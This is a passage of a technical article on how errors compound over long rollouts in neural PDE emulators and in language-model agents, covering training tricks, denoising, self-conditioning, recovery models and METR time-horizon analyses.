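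In experiments where a flow simply carried a pattern along in two dimensions, networks that use only nearby points tended to do better when trained with the diverted chain than with ordinary unrolling. The diverted chain requires a solver inside the training loop, and the software must be able to differentiate through it.

### The pushforward trick

Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, proposed a way to train on the network's own errors that takes less computation. They run the network once from a correct state, feed the output back in, and compare the second output with the correct state two steps after the start. Training computes gradients only through the second run and treats the first output as fixed data. They add this loss to the ordinary one-step loss.

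The error after two steps is the same as in unrolled training, but here ε(0) is fixed, so the additional loss can fall only if the network responds less to its earlier error or makes a smaller new one. The trick is noise training with a clean target, with the network's own error as the noise. It needs one extra run per example but avoids the memory needed to train through the whole chain. Brandstetter and colleagues found that adjusting the weights for both runs also seemed less stable. They are not sure why, but suspect that the network then makes the first error too small to be useful for training.

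They tested the trick on an equation that forms shock waves, running each model for 1,000 steps. A run failed when its average error exceeded 10 percent of the solution's largest value. Models trained with the trick ran far longer before failing than those trained without it. Training with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 made rollouts more stable but less accurate, and those models did worse than models trained with neither noise nor the trick.

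For a Fourier neural operator on the same equation, the accumulated error fell from 11.93 to 0.54. The trick does not account for all of this drop, because the improved model also predicted several time steps at once and so ran on its own output less often. The comparison model had used unrolled training, though, so it was not an especially weak baseline.

The trick does not always help. In *PDE-Refiner* (2023), Lippe, Veeling and colleagues tested it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and found that forecasts stayed closely correlated with the truth for 75.4 seconds with or without it. A likely explanation is that the baseline's errors already grew at about the system's natural rate, which left little excess amplification to remove.

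### Refining each step by denoising

PDE-Refiner instead reduces the one-step error, especially in detail so faint that ordinary training neglects it. The network first predicts the next state in the usual way. PDE-Refiner then adds noise to this prediction, which hides any detail weaker than the noise. The network estimates the noise from the noisy prediction and the previous state, and PDE-Refiner subtracts the estimate. It repeats the adding and subtracting with less noise each time, so each round can restore fainter detail.

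With three rounds, the paper's formula gives noise levels of about 0.076, 0.0058 and 0.00045. During training, the network receives the correct next state plus noise, so at each level it learns to recover only what that noise hides. Training the network to predict the error of its own first guess worked less well, because the strongest waves dominate that error too.

Three rounds extended accurate forecasts from 75.4 to 97.5 seconds, and eight rounds extended them to 98.3 seconds. A network with four times as many parameters reached only 79.7 seconds. The small final noise level also matters, since a diffusion model with a standard noise schedule reached 75.2 seconds, no better than the baseline.

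A 22-second gain is large for a chaotic system. If errors grow at a rate of about 0.1 per second, close to this equation's Lyapunov exponent, the starting error would have to be about nine times smaller to produce the same gain. The method does not change that growth rate, which is correct if the growth comes from the true dynamics.

The method runs the network once for the first prediction and once more for each round of refinement. Lippe, Veeling and colleagues report in *Modeling Accurate Long Rollouts with Temporal Neural PDE Solvers* that this takes 16 seconds for a two-dimensional flow, compared with 4 seconds for the ordinary network and 31 minutes for a classical solver.

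ACDM, a related emulator from TUM, generates the whole next state by gradually removing noise, given the previous state. It was trained without unrolling, yet all its runs on the transonic flow stayed stable for 200,000 steps. Denoising can therefore help with stability as well as accuracy, perhaps because generating each state afresh gives the network less opportunity to copy artefacts from the last one.

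### Correcting the state during the rollout

Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna (2025), in *Thermalizer*, leave the emulator unchanged and correct its state when it drifts. They train a separate diffusion model on individual snapshots of the flow, so it learns what a typical state looks like. A second output of this model estimates how much noise a given state seems to contain.

After each emulator step, the software checks whether this estimate is above a threshold. If it is, the software adds random noise of the estimated strength, and the diffusion model then removes noise until the state looks typical again. Otherwise, the emulator continues. In the recursion, each correction acts directly on the accumulated error e(n), without changing the network's one-step error or its Jacobian.

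They tested it on two turbulent flows. In the first, a two-dimensional fluid driven by a wave-shaped force, the main emulator showed visible errors after about 3,500 steps and had failed by step 5,000. With corrections, all 40 runs stayed stable for the full 10,000 steps. In the second, a two-layer model of a rotating fluid, one of the emulators needed only about 140 denoising steps per 10,000-step run. The noise check takes more computation than the denoising because it runs at every step, and each check takes 60 percent as much computation as the emulator step.

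The corrections do not restore the correct trajectory. The runs lost all resemblance to the reference solution within the first few hundred steps, and afterwards their error stayed about as large as the difference between unrelated states. The diffusion model can detect an unrealistic state, but it can't identify which of many realistic states is the right one. The method therefore suits climate simulations better than forecasts of particular days. Even the statistics had errors, with consistently too little kinetic energy in the two-layer flow after 100,000 steps.

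Unrolled training also had a large effect in the two-layer test. When Pedersen and colleagues trained the emulator on four-step rollouts, it remained stable for 20,000 to 50,000 steps without any correction. When they shortened the training rollouts to two steps to match their other emulators, it failed after about 4,000 steps.

Each pair of emulator and diffusion model needs its own search for thresholds. The method also assumes that the same states are typical at all times. In its present form it could not handle a seasonal cycle, because it would treat a January state as typical in July.

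### A latent solver and its error bound

Chen and Deng (2026) combine input noise with a generative model in *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation*. One network compresses the physical field into a representation with a twelfth as many numbers. A second uses flow matching to turn the current compressed state into the next one through 20 small updates. During training, they mix the current state with random noise, in proportions ranging from no noise to almost pure noise.

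They also derive a bound on the accumulated error. If the ideal step shrinks the distance between any two states by at least a factor ρ below 1, and the network deviates from the ideal step by at most B, the error can never settle above

B/(1 − ρ)

This is the damped regime of the single-factor recursion, where the error levels off at ε/(1 − a). Chen and Deng assume the condition on ρ, and they state that their experiments neither measure ρ nor verify that it is below 1. The condition also cannot hold everywhere if the ideal step reproduces chaotic dynamics, in which nearby states separate.

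The experiments are more informative than the bound. They cover 16 physical systems and include U-AFNO, a conventional neural emulator, among the baselines. The 20- and 40-step figures are averages over the 11 systems with long enough data.

| Steps | Latent solver, relative error | U-AFNO, relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 29.6% |
| 20 | 30.2% | 56.1% |
| 40 | 37.3% | 76.1% |

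The latent solver is slightly worse on a single step but has about half the error after 20 steps, so its advantage must come from how it handles its own errors. Removing input noise raised its ten-step error by 29 percent, while removing flow matching raised it by 155 percent, so noise explains less of the advantage than flow matching does.

On some systems the error leveled off, which is consistent with the bound. For the Gray–Scott reaction system, it was 25.2 percent after 20 steps and 21.8 percent after 40. In one of the vortex flows, however, it rose from 16.0 to 50.8 percent between the same steps. Forty steps are also few compared with the thousands in the other tests. Compression alone causes an error of about 3 percent, which improving the second network cannot remove.

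### How far training can go

Köhler argues that an emulator will eventually diverge on any sufficiently hard problem, however much it is trained. He expects long stable rollouts when the system is periodic or its statistics stay constant, and almost unlimited ones when it settles into a steady state. Systems that neither repeat nor keep the same statistics are difficult because they keep moving into conditions that the training data represent poorly.

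Limited accuracy is part of the problem. In his experiments, the error of neural emulators typically stops improving at around 1 percent, or 0.1 percent in the best cases, while a conventional solver can converge to machine precision. In the growing regime, though, better accuracy would only delay the failure.

TUM is more optimistic. It starts from the hypothesis that stability is "nothing special" and needs only a large enough network and well-chosen training settings. In its tests, several choices thought to be important made little difference. Predicting the change in state worked as well as predicting the whole state, and cutting the training data to an eighth did no harm as long as the data still covered the full cycle of vortices. Other types of network could also be stable, although only one of the plain residual networks was.

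The evidence for stability without special methods comes mostly from the easier task, a slow flow past a cylinder that repeats almost exactly. All the methods were stable there, and differences appeared only when the researchers made the network's layers eight times narrower. On the transonic flow, networks without unrolled training were unstable at every batch size. "Well-chosen settings" must therefore include training rollouts of at least eight steps, unless the emulator is a diffusion model.

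The two positions differ less than they seem to. Both of TUM's flows shed vortices in a regular pattern under constant conditions, and Köhler also expects long stable rollouts in such cases. Weather is harder because the seasons change the conditions. AIFS blew up within a simulated year despite being trained on rollouts, but Aurora's surface temperatures stayed stable for two years. Köhler's claim that every emulator must eventually fail on such problems is based on experience, not a theorem, and no finite stable run can refute it.

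## How errors build up over an agent's run

An agent's mistakes rarely have a size that anyone can measure, so the best-known argument about compounding error in language models counts them instead. Suppose that an agent takes each step correctly with probability p, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of success after t steps is

pᵗ

With p = 0.99 this falls to one half after 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 after about 693. However close p is to 1, the chance goes to zero as the task gets longer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this reasoning in a 2023 debate, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.)

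Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, separates the argument's algebra, which is correct, from its three premises, which are that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone. The last premise is the strictest. In terms of the earlier recursion, it means that old errors never shrink and that an error of any size counts as failure, so even a weather forecast would fail at its first step.

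The formula also has an optimistic side. Solving pᵗ = s for t gives the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s:

t = ln s / ln p

For even odds and p near 1, this is about 0.69/(1 − p), so an error rate ten times lower allows a task ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model's progress can therefore look negligible on single-step tests while the tasks it can finish get much longer.

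### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues also tested the premises, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and returns the new total. They ran seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

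All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5 percent per turn to produce that result. Larger models lasted more turns, although the small ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

Turn accuracy, a separate measure, is the share of turns in which the model correctly adds the new number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. A running sum is exactly neutral because it carries an old error forward unchanged, so a total that is 7 too high stays 7 too high. If errors merely accumulated, turn accuracy would stay flat, but it fell as the run went on. The assumption of a constant error rate is therefore wrong here, and the agent does worse than that assumption predicts.

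### Planting errors in the history

The decline had two plausible causes. The context gets longer with every turn, and models often do worse with long contexts. The context also fills up with the model's own wrong answers, which might lead to more of them.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the fraction that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate than on the first turn, which is the effect of length alone. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the fraction of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They explain it by the way a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes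 contains more mistakes.

Increasing model size largely removed the effect of length, but not the effect of earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as more errors were planted in it.

Self-conditioning supports LeCun's argument less than one might expect, because it can only begin after the first mistake, and in the pᵗ argument the task has already failed by then. Every run has an error-free history until its first mistake, so the early failures of Qwen3-32B must have another cause. Self-conditioning matters for agents that could still complete the task after a mistake, because it makes their later steps less reliable.

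How much damage it does depends on the strength of the feedback. As a simple model, suppose the chance of a new error is e₀ plus c times the fraction of earlier answers that were wrong. Over a long run, that fraction h settles where h = e₀ + c·h, so

h = e₀/(1 − c)

This has the same form as the damped regime of the recursion, where the error levels off at ε/(1 − a). With e₀ = 0.01 and c = 0.5, the error rate only doubles, to 2 percent. With c above 1, it would climb to its maximum. The planted-error experiment estimates c directly, as the slope of the error rate against the fraction of planted errors. A model can show a clear self-conditioning effect while c is still well below 1, in which case its error rate levels off.

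### Thinking, shorter histories and self-checks

Some models are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long passage of reasoning before each answer. When Sinha and colleagues turned on this thinking mode in the Qwen3 models, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many errors they planted in the earlier answers, even when every one was wrong. They suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken a model's tendency to continue a text in its existing style. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh, and the reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering its accuracy.

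Thinking also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. In a version of the task with many words per turn, models without thinking could not reliably add more than about six numbers. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 9,800 additions. These scores come from 2025 models and are a poor guide to the best current ones, but they cast doubt on the supposed limit of a few hundred steps.

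Gemma3-12B also performed well for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in its context, and shorter sliding windows helped more. This works here because each new total depends only on the previous total and the new word, so the model loses nothing it needs. But a coding agent that kept only its last few actions would lose the user's instructions.

Asking the Gemma3 models to check their own previous totals raised accuracy at first, but the checks filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

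To see whether self-conditioning occurs outside the running sum, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar happened in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are much weaker evidence than the results with planted errors. An agent may repeat a failed action because its history contains that action or because it never knew a better one, and the only way to tell which is to change the history.

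### Evidence from 2026

No one seems to have published a repeat of the planted-error experiment on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether these models self-condition. Newer studies address related questions, often with small or older models.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small-model agents that repeat a tool call right after it fails. The environment runs the call and reports the failure, so the agent does not have to judge its own work. The study measures whether this report makes the model less likely to produce the same call again, and links the repetition to earlier evidence that a sentence becomes more likely each time it appears in the context. It also notes that clearing the history removes the diagnosis along with the bad example, whereas removing old errors from the running sum loses nothing useful.

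*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) uses the same family of Qwen3 models and measures the chance of failure at each of many trivial steps. The model has to process an item and keep a counter, which it writes down and reads back at every step. Inserting blocks of extra text into the context harmed the counter, which carries information from step to step, far more than it harmed the processing of the current item.

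Thinking may not always protect a model. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave reasoning models mathematics problems surrounded by long additional input and found that they reasoned for less time and checked themselves less often. Inserting a sentence that told the model to check everything again improved accuracy, but the improvement was larger without the additional input. A long agent run produces a lot of additional input. The thinking models in the running-sum test may have been unaffected by their own errors partly because each turn was short and simple.

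### Errors that the agent can undo

The pᵗ argument also assumes that no error can be undone. Miranda proposes testing it against an alternative model in which the agent is either on track or off track, and has some chance of getting back on track after leaving it. A program that checks each step, such as the proof checker Lean, makes this recovery possible by prompting the system to go back and try again.

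Let e be the chance of leaving the track in one step, r the chance of returning to it, and q(n) the probability of being off track after n steps. Then

q(n+1) = (1 − r)·q(n) + e·(1 − q(n)) = (1 − e − r)·q(n) + e

This is the scalar recursion again, with 1 − e − r as the factor and e as the new error. The probability settles at e/(e + r). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the factor is 0.89 and the probability settles at about 9 percent.

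| Steps | Off track, no recovery | Off track, recovery rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 9% |
| 500 | 99% | 9% |

Without recovery, only 37 percent of runs are still on track after 100 steps, and hardly any are after 500. With recovery, the chance that the agent is off track soon stops depending on how long the run has lasted. Over 1,000 steps, such an agent goes off track about nine times, typically for about ten steps each time.

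The factor of 0.89 multiplies a probability across many runs, so it does not measure how much any particular mistake is amplified. A factor below 1 also does not guarantee that this probability stays low. Without recovery, the factor is 0.99, but the probability settles at 100 percent.

Which figure applies to a real task depends on how people judge the result. For a program that only has to pass its tests at the end, a repaired mistake does no harm, so the relevant figure is the 91 percent of the time that the agent is on track. If the agent sends money to the wrong account, returning to the correct plan may not recover the money. The better figure may then be the chance of a run with no mistakes, which is 37 percent after 100 steps in both columns.

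Most long tasks probably involve both permanent and recoverable errors. Suppose that one in ten errors in this example is permanent and the rest are recoverable as before. Half of the runs will then have suffered a permanent error after about 755 steps, compared with 69 steps when every error is permanent. Recovery lets the agent run about eleven times as long before reaching that point, but the success rate still declines exponentially. In the long run, permanent errors limit how long a task the agent can complete, however well it repairs the others.

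In this model, self-conditioning would mainly lower the recovery rate, r. If a context full of mistakes cut r from 0.1 to 0.01, the agent would be off track half the time instead of 9 percent of the time, even though it made its first mistake no sooner. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithms, reports that splitting a task into isolated pieces stops mistakes from spreading, but that the model solving it also needs to see enough of the surrounding work to notice and correct them.

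Vending-Bench, a test that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in February 2025, illustrates a low recovery rate. An agent runs a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is easy, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got caught in irrelevant loops, and they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the context filled up.

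The average profit over such runs describes neither the good ones nor the bad ones. The pattern fits the two-state model better than it fits a small error that grows smoothly, as in a weather emulator. Once an agent has derailed, its recovery rate is close to zero. The AI models in these runs are old, and newer ones may derail less often or recover more easily, but the average alone would not show which.

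### Half-lives and hazard rates

The largest body of data on long tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that times skilled people on software tasks and records how often AI agents complete the same tasks. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a version of pᵗ explains these data. If an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a human would need, its success rate on a task of length t is

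2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50 percent horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. The hazard rate, the chance of failing at a given point after no earlier failure, is constant. The formula implies that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR's estimates were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise, and took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

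Human success rates did not fit the formula. They were about 50 percent on tasks of an hour and a half and still above 20 percent at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 0.4 percent. (Ord's text gives 6.25 percent, which is the figure for six hours.) Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier mistakes, though Ord noted that combining results from people of different ability would also produce a slower decline.

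In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which adds one parameter, k:

2^(−(t/T)ᵏ)

When k = 1, this is the old formula. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, while the human value was about 0.37. The formula gives these success rates:

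| Task length | Constant hazard | Agents, k = 0.6 | Humans, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of the 50% horizon | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 1/10 | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 times as long | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant hazard implies, but worse on short ones. If an agent has a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, the longest task it could complete with 99 percent reliability would take a person about nine minutes under a constant hazard, but only about half a minute with k = 0.6. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull distribution and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are very uncertain, though much useful work requires such reliability.

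A falling hazard doesn't show that agents make fewer mistakes later in a task. The data record only whether each run succeeded, and the analysis treats a one-hour task and a two-hour task as if they were two moments in the same run. Ord had already warned in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look like a falling hazard even if the hazard were constant within every task. Suppose half of the tasks have a failure rate of 1 percent per minute and the other half 10 percent. The average starts at 5.5 percent. After 30 minutes, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is about 1.6 percent, even though no agent has become more reliable.

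There is good evidence that such a mixture exists. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task near the horizon had an independent 50 percent chance of success in each run, only about 3 percent of tasks would have the same result all six times, not two thirds. The outcome therefore depends more on which task the agent gets than on chance during the run. The agent may lack an ability that a particular task requires, or may make mistakes on it at a much higher rate, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

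Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give another reason to doubt that each minute a task takes a human adds the same risk of failure. They reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks without assuming any fixed relation between a task's length and its difficulty for AI. With a constant hazard per minute, a 30-minute task would carry 15 times the risk of a 2-minute one, but they found that difficulty hardly changed between those lengths and rose steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

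### What growing time horizons imply

METR estimated that the best model's horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and was about an hour in March 2025. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that progress was rapid but becoming harder to measure.

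Autoregressive models now complete software tasks that take a skilled person hours. This is strong evidence against the practical conclusion that LeCun drew from pᵗ, but not against the formula itself. If one human minute counts as one step, the formula gives an error rate of 1.15 percent per step for a one-hour horizon and 0.072 percent for a 16-hour horizon. Because errors compound, raising step accuracy from 98.85 to 99.93 percent is enough to lengthen the horizon from one hour to 16.

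Better recovery could have produced the same growth. In the example with permanent errors, an agent that made just as many mistakes but could undo nine tenths of them lasted eleven times longer. Agents have probably improved both by making fewer mistakes and by recovering from more of them, but a success rate at the end of a run doesn't show how much each contributed. To measure that, researchers need to record where mistakes occur within runs and what happens to them afterwards.

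METR's time horizon is also a poor measure of compounding because it is measured in human working time, whereas Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of actions it requires. METR stresses that its time horizon indicates a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions, so a task that takes a person many hours may involve fewer steps than its length suggests. METR would also count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The pᵗ argument applies most directly to long chains of similar steps, such as the running sum, and most of METR's tasks are not such chains.

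The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in the version of its task suite introduced in January 2026, and estimated the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

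Models seem to do less well on work without a clear test of success. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal research work. At 80 percent reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's.

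One possible explanation is that judgment is harder to train than coding. Another is that coding agents may recover from mistakes sooner. When a test fails, a coding agent learns that it has gone off track, often within a step or two of the mistake. An agent that chooses a poor research direction may get no such signal for weeks, so even with the same error rate it would spend far more of its time off track.

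## Measuring error growth in an agent

In principle, a researcher can measure an emulator's amplification factor simply by running the network from two slightly different states and comparing the distance between them before and after the step. For an agent, the researcher must first decide what counts as its state and how to measure the distance between two states. Published attempts make these choices very differently, and some assume the amplification factor instead of measuring it.

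### A wrong number planted in a ledger

Error growth is easiest to measure when the state is a single number. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B keeps a ledger for 400 steps with its thinking mode off. Each message contains a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random token. The model should reply with a running count of the records, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code has appeared before, the model should report a duplicate instead. All its replies, right or wrong, stay in its context.

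Left alone, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. The study then altered one reply in the history, at or shortly after step 100, so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The error neither grew nor shrank, so the amplification factor was 1.

Like the running sum, the count is neutral because the task requires the model to carry the previous value forward. The model could have repaired the count, however, by recounting the earlier records, which were still in its context.

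When the software stated the correct count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps. The factor was then effectively 0, because the model took the count from the reminder instead of from its own last reply.

The sums have a factor of 0 without any help. Each depends only on the current record, so a wrong sum does not make the next one wrong. The difference became important when the study inserted a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before every message:

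| Part of the reply | Chance of a new error per step | Share of replies with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Running count | 0.7% | 63% |
| Code and sum | 0.6% | 0.6% |

New errors appeared in both parts at about the same rate, but the wrong counts persisted. If every counting error were permanent, a rate of 0.71 percent per step would make about 67 percent of the counts in a 400-step run wrong, close to the 63 percent observed. The irrelevant text caused the counting errors, since there were none without it. It had no clear effect on errors in codes and sums, although the data from one of the two machines are consistent with an increase of up to 62 percent.

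A single amplification factor for the whole agent would hide this difference. In a Jacobian for this small task, the entry would be 1 for the count and 0 for the sum.

The error rate in the ledger also rose in a way that could look like amplification, but the late steps were probably just harder. Errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19 percent per step before step 200 to 1.1 percent after it. Codes that repeat after 150 or 300 steps are harder to recognise and can only appear late in a run. The model also wrongly reported 39 new codes as duplicates after step 200, compared with one before. For codes that repeated after only 5 or 40 steps, it missed no more duplicates late in the run than early.

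A final experiment kept the irrelevant text in place for 200 steps. The count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs, but in none when an exact reminder also came before each message. Neutral text of the same length did not help. When the 15 runs received a single reminder after their first error, 8 returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later lost it again. In 5 runs, the model's next count continued from its own wrong value.

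These measurements are unusually clean, but they cover only one small model and a number that goes up by one each time. The software that wrote the reminders also had the right answer, which an agent's harness usually doesn't have.

### Telling a disturbance from chance

The model in the ledger study always chose the most likely token, so repeated runs were almost identical. Most agents choose tokens partly at random, so two copies can drift apart even without a disturbance. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured how much this matters. GPT-4o-mini repeatedly continued its own text for 30 steps, and software sorted the results into clusters of similar content. Partway through, Kaplanski inserted between 5 and 400 tokens of new text.

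With the largest insertions, about 67 percent of runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed twin. But two undisturbed twins also ended in different clusters about 35 percent of the time, so the insertions accounted for only about 32 percentage points. Without this comparison, the effect would have appeared about twice as large.

How often a disturbance lasted depended on how much history the loop kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, 36 percent of runs ended outside their original cluster after a 400-token insertion. When it kept the full history, about half did, and 75 to 80 percent did after a 1,500-token insertion. The model was the same in both cases, so stability here is a property of the model and its harness together. The clusters group texts only by topic, however, so a run can change cluster without making a mistake.

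An average growth factor can also mislead when a disturbance usually has almost no effect but occasionally makes a run far longer, because the average describes neither outcome. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbed agents in several ways and compared the length of each run with that of an undisturbed one. The median ratio was between 0.82 and 1.11 in all 28 comparisons, but for two kinds of disturbance the mean number of input tokens nearly doubled because a few runs fell into long loops.

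### Comparing an agent's state with the true one

Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, a paper for a conference in May 2027, try to measure the error at every step of ordinary tasks. They use an agent's log to reconstruct the state of the world that its actions and statements imply. They then build the true state separately, from sources such as a simulator's records or a database. Each state has up to seven parts, including progress on the task, beliefs about the environment, broken rules and the current plan. The error at step t is

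e(t) = √(Σ wₖ·dₖ(t)²)

where dₖ is the distance between the two versions of part k and the weights wₖ add up to 1. They fix the weights before looking at the results and leave out any part that a benchmark does not record.

This is close to the wide definition of an agent's state, and it reveals accumulated error even when every action looks fine. Song and Cai score each action 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, then subtract the accuracy of the state, 1 − e(t). On GAIA questions, the gap reached 0.857 at intermediate conclusions. The average accuracy of the state there was therefore about 0.14 if every action was valid, and lower otherwise.

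The weights are a weak point because they set how many broken rules count as much as one wrong belief. Different weights would give different errors and possibly different growth rates.

On τ-bench Retail, a test in which agents handle customer requests using a database, errors came in bursts. A model with independent errors matched the average error rate but produced too few long bursts, which is further evidence against the independence assumed by pᵗ. A two-state Markov model, like the one used for the on-track and off-track agent, explained more of the clustering. The bursts therefore show that errors persist, as the wrong count did in the ledger, but not that they grow.

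Song and Cai tested growth more directly with pairs of runs on a controlled puzzle. They varied the dependency depth, roughly the length of the chain of earlier results that a step relies on. They used AIC, a standard score for how well a formula fits, to compare an exponential with a power law, tᵅ, as formulas for how the runs separate.

| Dependency depth | Pairs that favour a power law | Average AIC advantage of the power law | Steps until separation levels off |
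|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | −2.75 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.65 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.56 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.14 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 70% | 0.53 | 10.3 |

They describe the result as weak chaos, in which small differences grow more slowly than exponentially and stay bounded. A power law would fit the neutral regime, where equal errors add up to a total proportional to t. It would also give a Lyapunov exponent of zero, since (ln tᵅ)/t goes to zero as t grows.

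The evidence for a power law is weak. People usually treat an AIC difference below 2 as too small to decide between two formulas, and the power law's advantage is below 1 at every depth from 2 up. The separation also levels off after about ten steps, which is unsurprising because a finite puzzle limits how large it can get. A power law with α below 1 can flatten in a way that an exponential curve cannot, so the levelling off may explain why the power law fits better.

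These measurements also don't predict natural failures well. The amount of stress deliberately added to the puzzle predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing gives 0.5.) In ordinary Retail runs, early signs of stress predicted later errors with an AUROC of only 0.616, and task difficulty predicted them about as well.

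Agents also sometimes recover from wrong states. On ALFWorld, they left an incorrect state with probability 0.97 and a successful one with probability 0.82. They recovered easily, unlike the derailed agents in Vending-Bench, but they also went wrong easily.

### Three meanings of "spectrum"

Song and Cai also report a spectral exponent of 1.52 for 64-step puzzle runs. This exponent comes from the spectrum of the agent's error over time, which shows how much of the error's variation is slow and how much is fast. It does not describe the eigenvalues of a Jacobian or the energy at different spatial scales.

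The spectral exponent α describes how the strength of variation changes with frequency f, in proportion to 1/fᵅ. Independent errors vary equally at all frequencies, so their α is 0. A neutral system that adds an independent random error at every step performs a random walk, for which α is about 2. Song and Cai found values from 1.38 to 1.52 across run lengths and interpreted them as a sign of long-range dependence.

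A much simpler process gives nearly the same number. Take the single-factor recursion with a = 0.9 and a random new error at each step:

e(n+1) = 0.9·e(n) + ε(n)

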